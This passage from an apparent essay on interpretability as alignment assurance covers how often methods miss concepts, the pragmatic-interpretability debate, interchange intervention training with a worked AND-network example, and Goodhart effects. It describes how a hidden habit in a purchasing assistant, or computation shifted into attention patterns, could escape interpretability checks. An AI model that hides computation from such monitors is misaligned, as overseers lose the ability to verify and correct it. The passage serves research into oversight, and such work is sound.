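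Whether that is enough depends on which concepts are missing. If the method misses 10% of occurrences at random, a habit that affects many decisions will soon be detected, since the chance of missing it ten times in a row is one in ten billion. Observing more decisions doesn't help if the method always misses the same 10% of concepts. Results on sparse autoencoders suggest that such consistent misses are common, because the autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Other techniques would have to be good at finding those particular concepts, and nobody can check that without some idea of what the concepts are.

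The pragmatic position is still a defensible research plan, because methods that work on today's models can reduce risk now, whereas a full account of a large network may never arrive. The disagreement is mainly about what happens to the longer-term goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods but has to beat them on the same tests. Projects then continue because they improve a score, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that researchers can seldom predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory.

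For an alignment target, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The no-bypass condition requires a good account of one variable and a test of everything else, and that test could itself serve as a proxy task. It doesn't require the account of the whole network that the Google DeepMind team stopped pursuing. Partial understanding can't provide assurance about the parts it missed, so an operator who wants that assurance has to test those parts separately.

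### Training a network to fit its abstraction

Instead of looking for a network that already meets the target, developers could train one to meet it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. The developer writes a high-level model and decides which part of the network should hold each of its variables. During training, she performs matching interchange interventions on the network and the high-level model, then adjusts the weights to bring the network's answer closer to the model's. For one variable V, the loss is

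Σ Loss( Model(b; V ← V(s)), Network(b; N ← N(s)) )

where N is the part of the network that holds V, and the sum runs over all pairs of inputs b and s. If this loss reaches zero, the high-level model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. The reverse isn't true, because the abstraction can hold while the loss is still above zero.

Their smallest example is a network that computes x₁ AND x₂ with two hidden units:

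unit 1 = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

unit 2 = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The output is true if the two units add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 on the input (1, 1) and stay below 1 on the other three inputs, so the network is always right. In the high-level model, unit 1 represents x₁ and unit 2 represents x₂. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 1) and gives unit 1 its value from (1, 0). Since x₁ is 1 on both inputs, the output should still be true. But the total is now 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, so the network outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. After a single training update, all 32 succeed. The update doesn't change the network's outputs on the four ordinary inputs, so no behavioural test could have distinguished the two versions.

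Some computation outside the abstraction remains after the update. Unit 1 still receives 0.05x₂, so its value is 0.5012 on the input (1, 0) and 0.5512 on (1, 1), although the high-level model treats the two inputs as identical. The difference is now too small to change an answer after any swap.

In larger networks, the method also affects the parts that hold no variable, but only indirectly. If the purchasing assistant's habit changes the answer after a swap, the loss goes up and training weakens the habit's effect on the choice. This happens only on pairs of orders that the developer includes. If she trained the XOR network only on inputs where t is 0, the second route would never cause an error, so the loss would not push training to remove it. Interchange intervention training can therefore stop the remainder from affecting the output on the cases it covers, but it doesn't remove the remainder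 itself.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, the network sees four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should report. The others involved following instructions in a grid world and judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. On all three, the method gave better results than multi-task training or adding extra examples, on both generalisation and interchange tests. These results are encouraging, but the researchers could write down the causal structure of these benchmark tasks in advance, which is much harder for most of what a large model does.

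Training on a measure may also make it less informative about what it was supposed to track. Santos-Grueiro cites a broad literature on this problem, often called Goodhart's law. Interchange training is partly protected because the abstraction holds, by definition, when the network passes the swaps over all pairs of inputs. A perfect score over all pairs therefore guarantees the abstraction, but it doesn't guarantee completeness, which the score was never designed to measure.

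Measures of the remainder lack this protection. If a developer trains a network to reduce the influence of error nodes in its attribution graphs, the network could improve its score by doing less unexplained computation, or by moving that computation into its attention patterns, which the graphs treat as fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues left some of their tests out of training for a similar reason.

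The operator could do the same, training on interchange swaps and saving the search for harmful changes until the end. But the search becomes a training signal once she uses it to choose between versions. If each flawed version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and she tests flawed versions until one passes, she has about a 69% chance of accepting one within the first eleven tests.
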